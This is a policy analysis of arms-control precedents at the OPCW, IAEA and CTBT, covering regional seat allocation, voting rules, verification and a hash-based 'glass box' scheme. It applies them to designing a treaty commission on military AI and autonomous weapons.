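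In 2025 Armenia also stood and lost, after the Eastern European group failed to agree on a list with only as many candidates as seats, Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW reports in *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. States from other regions decided these contests, since the group has only 23 members and 140 states voted in 2024.

The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributes Russia's first defeat to its war against Ukraine and its violations of the convention. These evidently counted for more than the size of its chemical industry. Russia almost certainly has the largest in its region, so it should "as a rule" have received the one Eastern European seat reserved on that basis, but the rule did not protect it once the region stopped agreeing on slates.

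Exclusion from the council deprived Russia of a vote there and the bargaining power that goes with it. But Russia is still a member of the OPCW, votes in the conference and can follow the council's sessions as an observer. It still has to answer other states' questions about its compliance, such as the request for clarification that five European states made in March 2026.

The council may also have found it easier to agree without Russia. Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025) reported that in 2025 the council agreed on a budget by consensus for the first time since 2018 and, after ten straw polls, settled on one of eleven candidates for Director-General. The representation did not attribute this to Russia's absence. The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 had removed the subject that most divided the council and could explain the change just as well.

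Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, objects that states with common military and political interests now hold more than a third of the council's seats, as Telyashev (2026) reports in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. If he means NATO, the claim is just possible. NATO members will hold four of the five Eastern European seats from 2027, so they would have 14 of the 41 seats if they also held all ten Western ones. Decisions of substance need two thirds of the council's members, so 14 states could block a decision but would be far too few to pass one.

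The method of selection can determine whether a state keeps its seat. Russia has stayed on the IAEA's Board of Governors throughout the war in Ukraine because the outgoing Board designates it, without a vote by the General Conference.

### Who belongs to a region

Sharing seats by region works only if every state belongs to a region. The IAEA's statute names eight areas but does not list their members, and each area's group decides whom to admit. A state that no group accepts cannot stand for election. Diplomats call such states "arealess". There were 17 in 2023, and 12 remained by September 2026, according to Mayhew.

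Kazakhstan complained in 2021 that it had been trying to join a regional group for 30 years. In 2025 it nominated itself for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to fill. The threat of a contested vote led to hard bargaining on the conference floor, and the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan unless a member objected by November. No member objected.

Israel's case is harder. In 1998 Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but it takes effect only once the Board adopts and the conference confirms a list assigning every state to an area. Two safeguards met the Arab group's concerns. The list needs 90% of the votes in both bodies, and any later change to it needs consensus in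 the areas affected. The Board has never adopted a list. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

The amendment also needs acceptance by two thirds of the agency's members. That target rises as the agency grows, from 96 acceptances in 2007 to 120 in 2025, when the amendment had 68. In a statement to the agency, Israel (2025) praised the "Group of Friends" of states that campaigns for members that belong to no area.

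The CTBT's negotiators avoided the gap by assigning every state to a region in an annex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that the conference can add a newly formed state by a two-thirds vote but can move a state between regions only by consensus. The annex puts Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, with Iran. When Iran signed the treaty in 1996, it attached a declaration that objected to Israel's placement and warned that confrontation within the group would make it very hard to form the council. Israel has named equal status in the treaty's organs as one of its considerations in deciding whether to ratify.

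The treaty cannot enter into force until both states ratify it, so the dispute over one regional group could hold up the whole organisation. The dispute is probably not the main obstacle, though. Seven other required states have not ratified either, and in 2025 Israel also wanted stronger verification in the Middle East and cited the overall regional situation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*.

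A treaty on military AI could borrow the UN's five regional groups, as the OPCW did. Israel already belongs to the Western group at the UN and Kazakhstan to the Asian one, so states would not have to reopen the disputes over where to place them. This seems to be one of the safer inferences from the precedents.

### How equal the OPCW's seats are

The OPCW's 193 parties are all UN members except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, plus the Cook Islands, Niue, Palestine and the Holy See. The table places the Holy See in the Western group and the other three additions in Asia. It counts the alternating seat as half a seat each for Asia and Latin America. The last two columns assume that the largest chemical producers always hold the seats meant for them and that the other parties take strict turns.

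| Region | Parties | Seats | Parties per seat | Seats for large industries | Parties per remaining seat | A two-year term every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 5.8 | 3 | 8.2 | 16 years |
| Asia | 56 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 4 | 9.5 | 19 years |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 4.6 | 1 | 5.5 | 11 years |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3 | 6.7 | 13 years |
| Western European and other states | 29 | 10 | 2.9 | 5 | 4.8 | 10 years |
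| All | 193 | 41 | 4.7 | 16 | 7.1 | 14 years |

A Western state has about twice the representation of an Asian or African one. If seats were allocated by the number of parties in each region, the Western group would have 6 instead of 10, Africa would have 11, and Asia would have 12. Allocating them by population would shift the balance further, since Asia has more than half of the world's people but less than a quarter of the seats.

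The industry seats make the regions more equal in one respect, but they increase inequality among states within each region. A state without a large chemical industry has a much lower chance of a seat than its region's average, and among such states, those in the Western group still have about twice the chance of those in Asia. A small Asian state might wait 19 years for two years on the council, while a neighbour with a large industry may hold a seat continuously.

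The formula also dates from 1992, and much of the world's chemical production has since moved to Asia, especially China. The convention allows the conference to review the council's composition, but only after parties have fully met their obligations to destroy chemical weapons and production facilities. A majority of the council must also request the review, so it can't begin without the support of states that already hold seats.

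### The case for seats for capable states

In 1956 Belgium, then a large producer of uranium, argued that producers had a right to be represented because there would be no agency without them. There are two stronger reasons to include the states that have a technology. A treaty limiting the technology mostly limits those states, and they are unlikely to accept decisions from a body that excludes them. They also employ most of the people who can tell whether an inspector's finding is technically sound.

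Critics objected immediately. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation" in the atomic age, and Egypt wanted states to prove their claims to be advanced. States have continued to object. In 1988 the Philippines said nothing could justify different classes of membership in a body open to all states, and from 2015 Iran attacked the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", as Mayhew recounts.

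The more practical worry is that the states under supervision end up supervising themselves. This is partly true at the OPCW, where the states with large chemical industries have the most plants to inspect and hold 16 seats, too few to pass a decision but enough to block one if they all vote together. The convention also excludes both the accuser and the accused from the council's vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that one party demands on another's territory. At the IAEA, by contrast, five of the designated members are the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises and exempts from its inspection duty, so they mostly judge other states' compliance.

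On balance, the case for reserving some seats for the most capable states looks stronger, at least for military AI, because a commission without the United States and China would supervise states that matter much less. The OPCW counts such states within their regional shares and makes them face an election, which gives the other members more influence over them than the IAEA's approach does. But the conference can then vote out a major power, as it did with Russia, and a power that has lost its seat has less reason to cooperate.

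### What could replace "chemical industry"

The following criteria for military AI are inferred from the precedents and do not come from a published proposal. (A draft treaty on superintelligence does propose a council of 15 seats, but for a different purpose.)

The IAEA's experience suggests that a perfect measure for dividing seats is unlikely to be found. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of dividing the Board's seats among areas: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. An expert group in the 1990s got fair support for a list of indicators for designated seats, but could not agree on how much each should count.

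| Criterion | States it would favour | Public data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending | United States, China, Russia, Germany, India | Good, published yearly | Counts pensions and tanks as well as software |
| Advanced chips | United States, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, China | Fair, mostly from companies | Most chips serve civilian uses |
| Deployed autonomous weapons | United States, China, Russia, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine | Poor, often secret | Rewards states for fielding more |
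| Exports of armed drones and similar weapons | Türkiye, China, Israel, United States, Iran | Fair | Shows the aircraft, but not how autonomous it is |
| Use on a state's territory | Ukraine, Libya, Azerbaijan, Iran, Palestine | Uneven, from UN panels and the press | Changes with each war, and facts are disputed |

Military spending is the nearest match to the OPCW's criterion, because outsiders can look it up. The five states in the table accounted for about 60% of world military spending in 2024, according to SIPRI. A spending criterion would also yield candidates in every region, such as Algeria and Morocco in Africa and Brazil and Mexico in Latin America. But spending is a poor measure of military AI, since a state could buy thousands of cheap autonomous drones without moving up the list.

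A criterion based on chips would fit better with a treaty that monitors computing power, the kind Andersson Sundén and colleagues have in mind. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could not hold a seat because most countries do not recognise it as a state. The criterion would also leave Africa and Latin America with almost no qualified candidates.

The number of deployed systems is the criterion closest to the treaty's subject, but it is the worst to administer. The council would first have to decide which weapons are autonomous, which the Geneva text leaves unclear, and then rely on each state's own count. A government could strengthen its claim to a seat by overstating its arsenal or expanding it. Counting exports has some of the same problems, although false export claims are harder to make because they can be checked against buyers and shipping records.

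The three treaties have no equivalent to seats for countries where such weapons are used. These seats would bring in governments that know the effects at first hand, and would help correct a bias, since every other measure favours suppliers. But the evidence of where the weapons have been used is often thin. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone capable of attacking without an operator had been used in Libya, but it is still unclear whether the drone chose any target by itself. A state under attack may also be a leading user of these weapons, as Ukraine is.

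The CTBT offers a different kind of criterion: when filling seats, its regions may consider what a state contributes to verification. For military AI, that contribution could be test ranges, trained inspectors, or a government institute that evaluates models, so a state could strengthen its claim to a seat only by improving oversight. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore would have strong claims, and Kenya might too, since it has joined the international network of such institutes.

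A workable rule might reserve about a third of each region's seats, as the CTBT does, and let the region choose whether to fill them based on spending, exports or contributions to verification. This would move the argument about how to weight these criteria from the global level to the regions. With the OPCW's seat numbers, the Western group would have five reserved seats for the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Türkiye and others. Eastern Europe would have one, and both Russia and Ukraine would claim it. Unless the treaty gave that region at least two reserved seats, the first election would be a vote on the war between them.

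## How a commission votes

Each member state has one vote, but the voting rule determines how much power that vote gives it. Under a consensus rule, any one member can block a decision. On the IAEA's Board of Governors, a member that opposes a decision usually needs enough allies to outvote or tie the decision's supporters.

### The thresholds

A consultative commission of two states decides by consensus because a vote could only be unanimous or tied. Larger bodies have chosen the same rule, including the CCW and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Wasil and colleagues recount accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Arrangement's control lists.

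Most decisions of the IAEA's Board need a simple majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The agency's budget and the choice of a Director General need a two-thirds majority.

A decision of substance in the OPCW's council needs two thirds of all 41 members, so 28 votes can pass it and 14 states can block it. FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021) points out that an abstention can have the same effect as a "no". (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that campaigns for tougher action against Russia.) The Iran resolution would have failed under this rule, because it would have needed 24 votes from the Board's 35 members.

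The OPCW's conference decides questions of substance by two thirds of those voting for or against, so abstentions do not count. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the chair to defer such a vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek consensus. Questions of procedure need only a simple majority. If it is unclear which kind a question is, the convention treats it as one of substance unless two thirds decide otherwise, so a simple majority cannot avoid the higher threshold by calling a disputed decision procedural.

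| Decision | Rule | Votes needed | States that can prevent it | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any decision in a consultative commission | Consensus | All | 1 | Nothing changes |
| Most IAEA Board decisions | Majority of those voting | 18 if all 35 vote | 18 if all 35 vote | Nothing changes |
| OPCW council, matters of substance | Two thirds of all members | 28 of 41 | 14 | Nothing changes |
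| OPCW council, stopping a challenge inspection | Three quarters of all members | 31 of 41 | 11 | The inspection goes ahead |
| CTBT council, approving an on-site inspection | Fixed number | 30 of 51 | 22 | No inspection |
| CTBT council, ending an inspection early | Majority of all members | 26 of 51 | 26 | The inspection continues |
| OPCW conference, matters of substance | Two thirds of those voting | 129 if all 193 vote | 65 if all 193 vote | Nothing changes |

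### The default outcome

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead automatically unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Eleven members can therefore ensure that it proceeds by voting against stopping it or by abstaining. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in this vote. If both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, and nine are enough to ensure that the inspection proceeds.

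The CTBT has the opposite default. An inspection would need 30 of its council's 51 votes, so 22 states could prevent one. A CTBT inspection would therefore require 59% of the council to vote for it, while an OPCW inspection goes ahead if 27% of the council does not vote against it. The default changes once a CTBT inspection has begun. The council would receive a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection would then continue unless 26 members voted to end it. The 22 states that could have prevented the inspection would be too few to end it.

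The default matters because many states abstain when great powers quarrel. After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Russia proposed a joint British-Russian investigation. FDD reports that six council members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. The states that voted against it did not necessarily want to inspect Russia, but suppose the council had split the same way over an inspection there, with 15 in favour and six against. An inspection that needed a two-thirds vote would have failed by 13 votes. A challenge inspection would have gone ahead, because its opponents would have been 25 votes short of the number needed to stop it.

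Neither default has had a real test. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the CTBT is not in force.

### From consensus to voting at the OPCW

*Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus, 2022) reports that the OPCW almost always made substantive decisions by consensus in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 15 years. The Syrian government's use of chemical weapons ended this practice. In 2016 the OPCW's council voted 28 to 4, with nine abstentions, to inspect certain sites in Syria. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if one supporter had abstained.

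In November 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had named those responsible for attacks. The OPCW's members then called a special session of the conference, which in June 2018 voted 82 to 24 to create a new team to identify the perpetrators. That November, Russia and China tried to postpone the team's work but lost the vote 82 to 30, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*.

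Caves and Carus count ten more decisions in the next three years that passed despite opposition from Russia, China and Iran, four in the council and six in the conference. Five of them adopted annual budgets and one adopted an annual report, so the disputes now extended to routine business. FDD's count is higher because it includes proposals that failed. FDD found 29 recorded votes from October 2018 to March 2021, and its *Two Years On, Syria’s Suspension from the OPCW Was Beneficial* (2023) lists another 11 up to March 2023. These two counts may overlap by one, since the second includes a budget that the conference took up in late 2020. FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) adds three from later in 2023.

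The table shows some of the contested decisions that passed. The abstentions for June 2018 come from The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis of the conference's votes.

| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | For, as share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Council | Inspections in Syria | 28 | 4 | 9 | 68% |
| June 2018 | Conference | Team to identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 27 | 42% |
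| April 2021 | Conference | Suspension of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 45% |
| October 2021 | Council | Budget for 2022–2023 | 31 | 3 | 7 | 76% |
| Late 2021 | Conference | No aerosols that act on the central nervous system in law enforcement | 85 | 10 | 33 | 44% |
| October 2023 | Council | Budget for 2024–2025 | 34 | 4 | 3 | 83% |
| Late 2023 | Conference | Limits on transfers that could help Syria's programme | 69 | 10 | 45 | 36% |

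Each of the four conference decisions in the table received yes votes from fewer than half of the OPCW's members. All four would have failed under the council's rule, which would have required 129 votes.

Votes have since become rarer. In November 2025 the conference adopted its annual report, its budget and a decision on Syria without a recorded vote. Objectors "dissociated" themselves afterwards, which put their objections on record without forcing a vote. According to the OPCW, China, Iran and Russia dissociated themselves from the annual report, Russia from the budget and Brazil from the Syria decision. The United States did the same when Iran won a council seat. The threat of a vote probably helped restore consensus, because a state that expects to lose gains little by insisting on one.

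### Do outvoted powers stop cooperating?

The best evidence for voting is that the OPCW could investigate responsibility for the attacks in Syria after a veto stopped the UN from doing so. Within the OPCW, the review conference, held every five years, adopts its final document only by consensus, and Russia and a handful of other states blocked it in May 2023. Later that year, however, the annual conference, which can decide by vote, adopted a budget by 98 votes to 8 despite Russia's opposition, FDD reports.

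Russia, China and Iran argue that majority voting on matters of substance goes against the intent of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They say that creating the investigation team and restricting chemicals in law enforcement both required amendments to the convention, which fail if any party votes against them. Together with Syria, they declared that the decision on law enforcement had no legal effect on the parties' rights and obligations. According to TASS, Russia's mission has called for a return to consensus and says that countries of the "Global South" increasingly want this too.

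Caves and Carus considered whether the three outvoted powers would comply outwardly, ignore the decisions or leave. Of the adverse possibilities, they thought it most likely that the powers would ignore major decisions, and noted that all three were already obstructing the investigation team. They doubted that any of the three would stay away from meetings while still a member. When the Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council in 1950, the council authorised an American-led force to defend South Korea.

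So far this assessment looks right. Russia, China and Iran were still members in late 2026, and Russia was still seeking a council seat. Opposition in the votes on chemical weapons fell from 24 states in 2018 to 10 in 2023. FDD credits Syria's suspension with making Russia less obstructive, but its 2024 memo also suggests Russia may have been protecting its seat. Western lobbying and anger over the invasion of Ukraine could also explain some of the change.

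The supporters' winning record also makes the voting system look more effective than it is. FDD notes that sponsors usually put a proposal to a vote only if they already have enough support to pass it. They have not tried to suspend Russia, and officials close to the OPCW told FDD that there was no desire to do so. The votes on Syria showed that a two-thirds majority can overcome a major power's protection of an ally, but penalising the major power itself is much harder.

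Voting can also make a body lose support among states that belong to neither side. The Trench warns that countries in the Global South may stop taking positions if every vote looks like a contest between East and West, and that this would undermine the legitimacy of the results. In the vote on Syria's suspension, 40 of the 52 African members abstained, were absent or had not registered. Abstentions in the conference's votes on Syria rose from 27 in 2018 to 45 in 2023, which supports the warning.

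### Voting rules for military AI

These precedents suggest that a commission for military AI should be able to investigate and publish easily but need broad support to punish. The scheme below, for a council of 41, is an inference from these precedents.

- **Opening an inquiry.** An inquiry requested by any party goes ahead unless 28 members vote to stop it. This is slightly easier than stopping a challenge inspection. Caves and Carus warn that an accused state could retaliate with requests of its own, so the council needs a realistic chance of rejecting abusive ones.
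- **Publishing a finding.** A majority of those voting is enough, as on the IAEA's Board. At least 14 members must vote in favour, so that a handful cannot speak for the council.
- **Updating a technical annex.** The annex might list the software changes that require a new legal review. A new entry takes effect after 90 days unless a party objects. If one does, the conference decides by two thirds of those voting. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure, but there the council first makes a recommendation.
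- **Suspending rights.** The council must recommend suspension with 28 votes, and two thirds of those voting in the conference must agree.

A major military power and its allies could block a decision if they held a third of the seats. Of today's powers, the United States is by far the most likely to reach that share. NATO members held 13 of the 41 seats on the 2024–2025 council, according to the membership list in OPCW's description of the council, one fewer than they needed to block a decision. In 2027 they can hold at most 12, because Australia and Switzerland hold two of the Western seats until May 2028, although the votes of Ukraine and Australia would bring the total to 14. In the council decisions in the table above, Russia's side never had more than four votes.

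In a hypothetical case, another state accuses the United States of using a targeting system without the required legal review. When the commission votes, 14 members side with the United States, 20 side with the accuser, and 7 abstain.

| Decision | Result under the scheme | Result if each needed 28 council votes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Goes ahead, with 14 of the 28 votes needed to stop it | Fails by 8 votes |
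| Publishing a finding | Passes by 20 votes to 14 | Fails by 8 votes |
| Updating the annex to prevent a repeat | Goes to the conference, where the result is uncertain | Fails by 8 votes |
| Suspending rights | Fails by 8 votes | Fails by 8 votes |

Under the OPCW's ordinary rule, 14 allied states could block any decision, even if the other 27 all voted against them. The scheme would expose the United States to an inquiry and a published finding but let it keep its rights. Votes on the annex are harder to predict. About 100 states vote for or against in a typical contested decision of the OPCW's conference. At that turnout, 34 votes are enough to block a decision, two more than NATO's 32 members could cast.

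Under this scheme, a finding adopted by 20 votes to 14 would have the support of less than half the council, and the United States could easily dismiss it as partisan. The secretariat should therefore publish its own factual report without a vote, leaving out military secrets, so that other states can judge the evidence themselves.

The other weakness is that Russia and China would probably demand consensus, because the rule on suspension would protect the United States but not them, as they have fewer allies to vote with them. Requiring consensus only for suspensions would make little difference, since a major power is unlikely to face one anyway. But if inquiries also required consensus, any member, including the accused, could stop an investigation before it began.

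## How a commission finds out what states are doing

The OPCW's council and the IAEA's Board get most of their information about a state from the state itself, because in both systems the state first submits a declaration, which inspectors then check.

### From the factory to the council

A company that handles chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists reports the quantities to a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. In Britain this office is part of the energy ministry and also handles inspections and licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Every year the authority declares to the OPCW's technical secretariat what the country's plants have made and what they plan to make.

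The lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. As OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains, Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry makes them only in small amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals are common commercial products. States also declare other plants that could make weapons-related materials, even if those plants currently make something harmless.

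The secretariat then chooses sites to visit. An ordinary chemical plant gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for 24 hours. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of scheduled chemicals that should not be there. They write a factual report within ten days, and the state may attach comments. The Director-General receives both within 30 days of the visit. The secretariat refers discrepancies it cannot resolve to the council.

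The secretariat made 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). There were 130 at "other" plants, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The plan is for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but the Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several states might prevent even 210. India (2025) told the conference that 241 had been the normal number until a few years earlier.

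Money is also tight. The OPCW's regular budget was €85.1 million in 2024 (OPCW, 2024). Its budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). The preliminary figure for 2027 was €82.0 million, and CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* records that the council took a decision on a draft budget for that year on 7 October 2026. Thirty-two states were behind with their payments when the conference adopted the 2026 budget, and late payments in 2025 forced the secretariat, which has about 500 staff, to take €3 million from its reserve.

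By August 2025 the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that states had declared. It had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with these weapons and 4,891 in industry. States had also destroyed 74 of their 97 declared production facilities and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. The last item from the eight declared stockpiles was an M55 rocket filled with sarin, which a plant in Kentucky processed on 7 July 2023, according to India's national authority, NACWC.

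### How the IAEA balances the books

Nuclear safeguards work more like an audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the accounts by measuring the material themselves. They also compare each building with its declared layout and leave cameras and seals behind, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes. At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for:

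*Unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock*

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 508.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is missing. With a combined measurement error of about 1 kg, that gap might be due to measurement error alone. A gap of 6 kg would need an explanation, since the IAEA assumes a state could make a first bomb from 8 kg of plutonium.

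The IAEA's secretariat reports its conclusions about each state to the Board once a year and raises serious problems sooner. In the early 2020s it carried out about 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year, with a safeguards budget of around €150 million. The agency has about 2,500 staff, though many work on reactor safety, medicine and other matters.

Both systems depend on objects that someone can count or weigh and on a measurement that the accused state has accepted in advance. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories that must keep passing its proficiency tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors told them apart without opening them, using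 a detector that measured the pattern of neutrons coming from the missile.

### What a declaration leaves out

Even thorough inspections of declared sites can miss secret ones. Inspections under the IAEA's older safeguards agreements concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, including Iraq's before 1991. States then agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and makes it easier for them to visit suspect places. Baker found no known major failure under this stronger system, which is encouraging, but a weapons programme that is still secret would not have been counted.

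The chemical weapons regime had the same weakness in Syria. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the weapons Syria had declared, more than 1,300 tonnes. But the OPCW's secretariat could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it documented chemical attacks after Syria joined the convention. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations were still open. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the old programme, and the secretariat had visited 20 of these sites since March 2025.

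In August 2025 weapons experts from the Assad era told the secretariat of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The secretariat asked the new authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, but the base was not safe to visit until January. When the inspectors arrived, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found components that may have come from the cylinders.

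This happened with heavy metal objects, in a country whose government was cooperating. A commission for military AI should expect worse.

### Why software is harder to count

Counting the drones in a depot does not show an inspector how many are autonomous. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) points out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch during its service between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that its software carries out. Inspectors could use a neutron counter to identify an SS-20 missile, but no detector could identify an autonomous drone in this way, because only the software differs.

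Software is also easy to hide and copy. A state could delete a banned targeting model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a memory card. By contrast, a state that wanted to keep back some of its chemical weapons had to store and guard tonnes of poison during the 26 years it took to destroy the declared stockpiles.

Armies have good reason to refuse to show inspectors their code, because an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one. Even with the code, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a state is complying. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. Researchers have since made progress in reading the inner workings of neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not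 yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking whether a human ordered a particular attack, rather than what the weapon could do.

### The glass box

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. They envisaged a treaty that would ban such weapons, apart from some defences against incoming missiles, but let armies keep using remotely controlled armed drones. A treaty organisation with inspectors would oversee it.

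The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A common type of hash has 256 bits, so the chance that an altered file would have the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The scheme has five steps:

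1. **The state makes an engagement record.** The record covers a short period up to and including the order to fire. It contains the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Those codes could sit in physical keys without which the weapon does not work. The state keeps the record.
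2. **A "glass box" on the console seals it.** The box stores a hash of the record, together with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the two together a "use of force identifier". They chose glass instead of black because the design of the box and its software would be public.
3. **A second glass box on the weapon records the shot.** It stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends the weapon its identifier by radio.
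4. **Inspectors collect the identifiers.** On periodic visits they download the contents of the boxes and check that the boxes work and that nobody has moved them. The organisation stores the identifiers, while the records stay with the state.
5. **The state discloses a record after an allegation.** If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation asks for the record of that engagement and checks it against the stored hash.

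This appeals to states because they give up almost nothing until someone accuses them. It also gives an honest state a way to clear its name.

### One engagement and a forged record

Imagine that a state has registered a control console and an armed drone. On 3 May, the operator marks a truck at 14:06:12 and gives the order to fire at 14:06:31. The state's computer saves the data from 14:05:00 until the order. The box on the console calculates a hash, which begins 7c1e, and stores it with the time 14:06:31. The box on the drone records a missile launch at 14:06:33 and receives the console's identifier a moment later.

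In June inspectors visit the base and download both boxes. They now have two times and some meaningless strings of characters.

In August a neighbouring state alleges that the drone chose its own target and hit an ambulance. The commission asks the accused state for the record and receives it. The commission calculates the file's hash and gets 7c1e, the same value as before, so this is the file that existed on 3 May. The order came two seconds before the launch, as it should have, and investigators can now watch what the operator saw.

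Suppose the video shows a red cross on the roof of the truck, and the state paints it out before handing over the file. The edited file's hash does not match the original's, and the state cannot change the original hash because the commission has had it since June. The commission therefore knows that the file is not the original, though it cannot tell what the original showed.

| What really happened | What the commission finds | What it can conclude |
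|---|---|---|
| A human gave the order and the state hands over the true record | The hash matches and the order precedes the launch | A command came from that console, and the record is unaltered |
| The state edited the record afterwards | The hash does not match | The file has changed, but its original content is unknown |
| The drone fired without an order | A launch with no identifier from a console | Probably autonomous fire, or else a broken radio link |
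| The operator approved the target without looking | The hash matches | The same as for a careful operator, unless the video gives it away |
| The state says it has lost the record | A stored hash but no file | An engagement took place at that time |
| The drone was never registered | Nothing | Nothing |

The treaty would need a rule for lost records. If losing a record carries no penalty, states with something to hide will let records go missing. The simplest solution would be to treat a missing record as a breach in itself, just as a company can break the law by failing to keep accounts.

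### What a matching record proves

A match establishes that a command was given and that nobody has altered the record since. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult. An officer could lend someone a key. A determined state could also feed false video into the recorder from the start, and the recorder would seal it the same way it seals real video.

The scheme cannot establish that the human exercised judgement. An operator who presses a button every time a light comes on will produce a perfect set of records. Gubrud and Altmann saw this difficulty and wanted the treaty to require that the commander have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Few armies would accept that today, because much of the appeal of military AI is that it assesses data for the commander. The records would at least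 let investigators see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, which is much more than they usually get.

Unregistered weapons are the larger weakness. The scheme depends on every remotely operated weapon having a box, and a state that plans to cheat would use drones without one. Inspectors would then learn of these drones only through wreckage, a witness or a lucky visit. Undeclared sites pose the same problem, but a drone is harder to find because it can fit in a car.

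Since 2013, armies have begun using cheap drones in enormous numbers. Ukraine alone built more than two million in 2024, by its government's count. Most fly once and explode, which would destroy the box on the weapon before an inspector could read it. Jamming has also become routine. It can cut the radio link that carries the identifier to the weapon, and it is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack on their own. The scheme still looks practical for large reusable drones and their consoles, but much less so for the small drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine.

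The design also has two weaknesses, though both look fixable. The first is that each identifier includes a time, so a thief who stole the database of identifiers would learn how many attacks a unit made and when. Gubrud and Altmann thought the thief would get only gibberish. Such a database would attract spies. The OPCW, for example, blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026. The boxes could store the times in encrypted form. The second weakness is that one hash seals the whole record, so the commission needs the whole file to check it. Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to reveal only selected details, which would be possible if each part of the record were sealed with its own hash.

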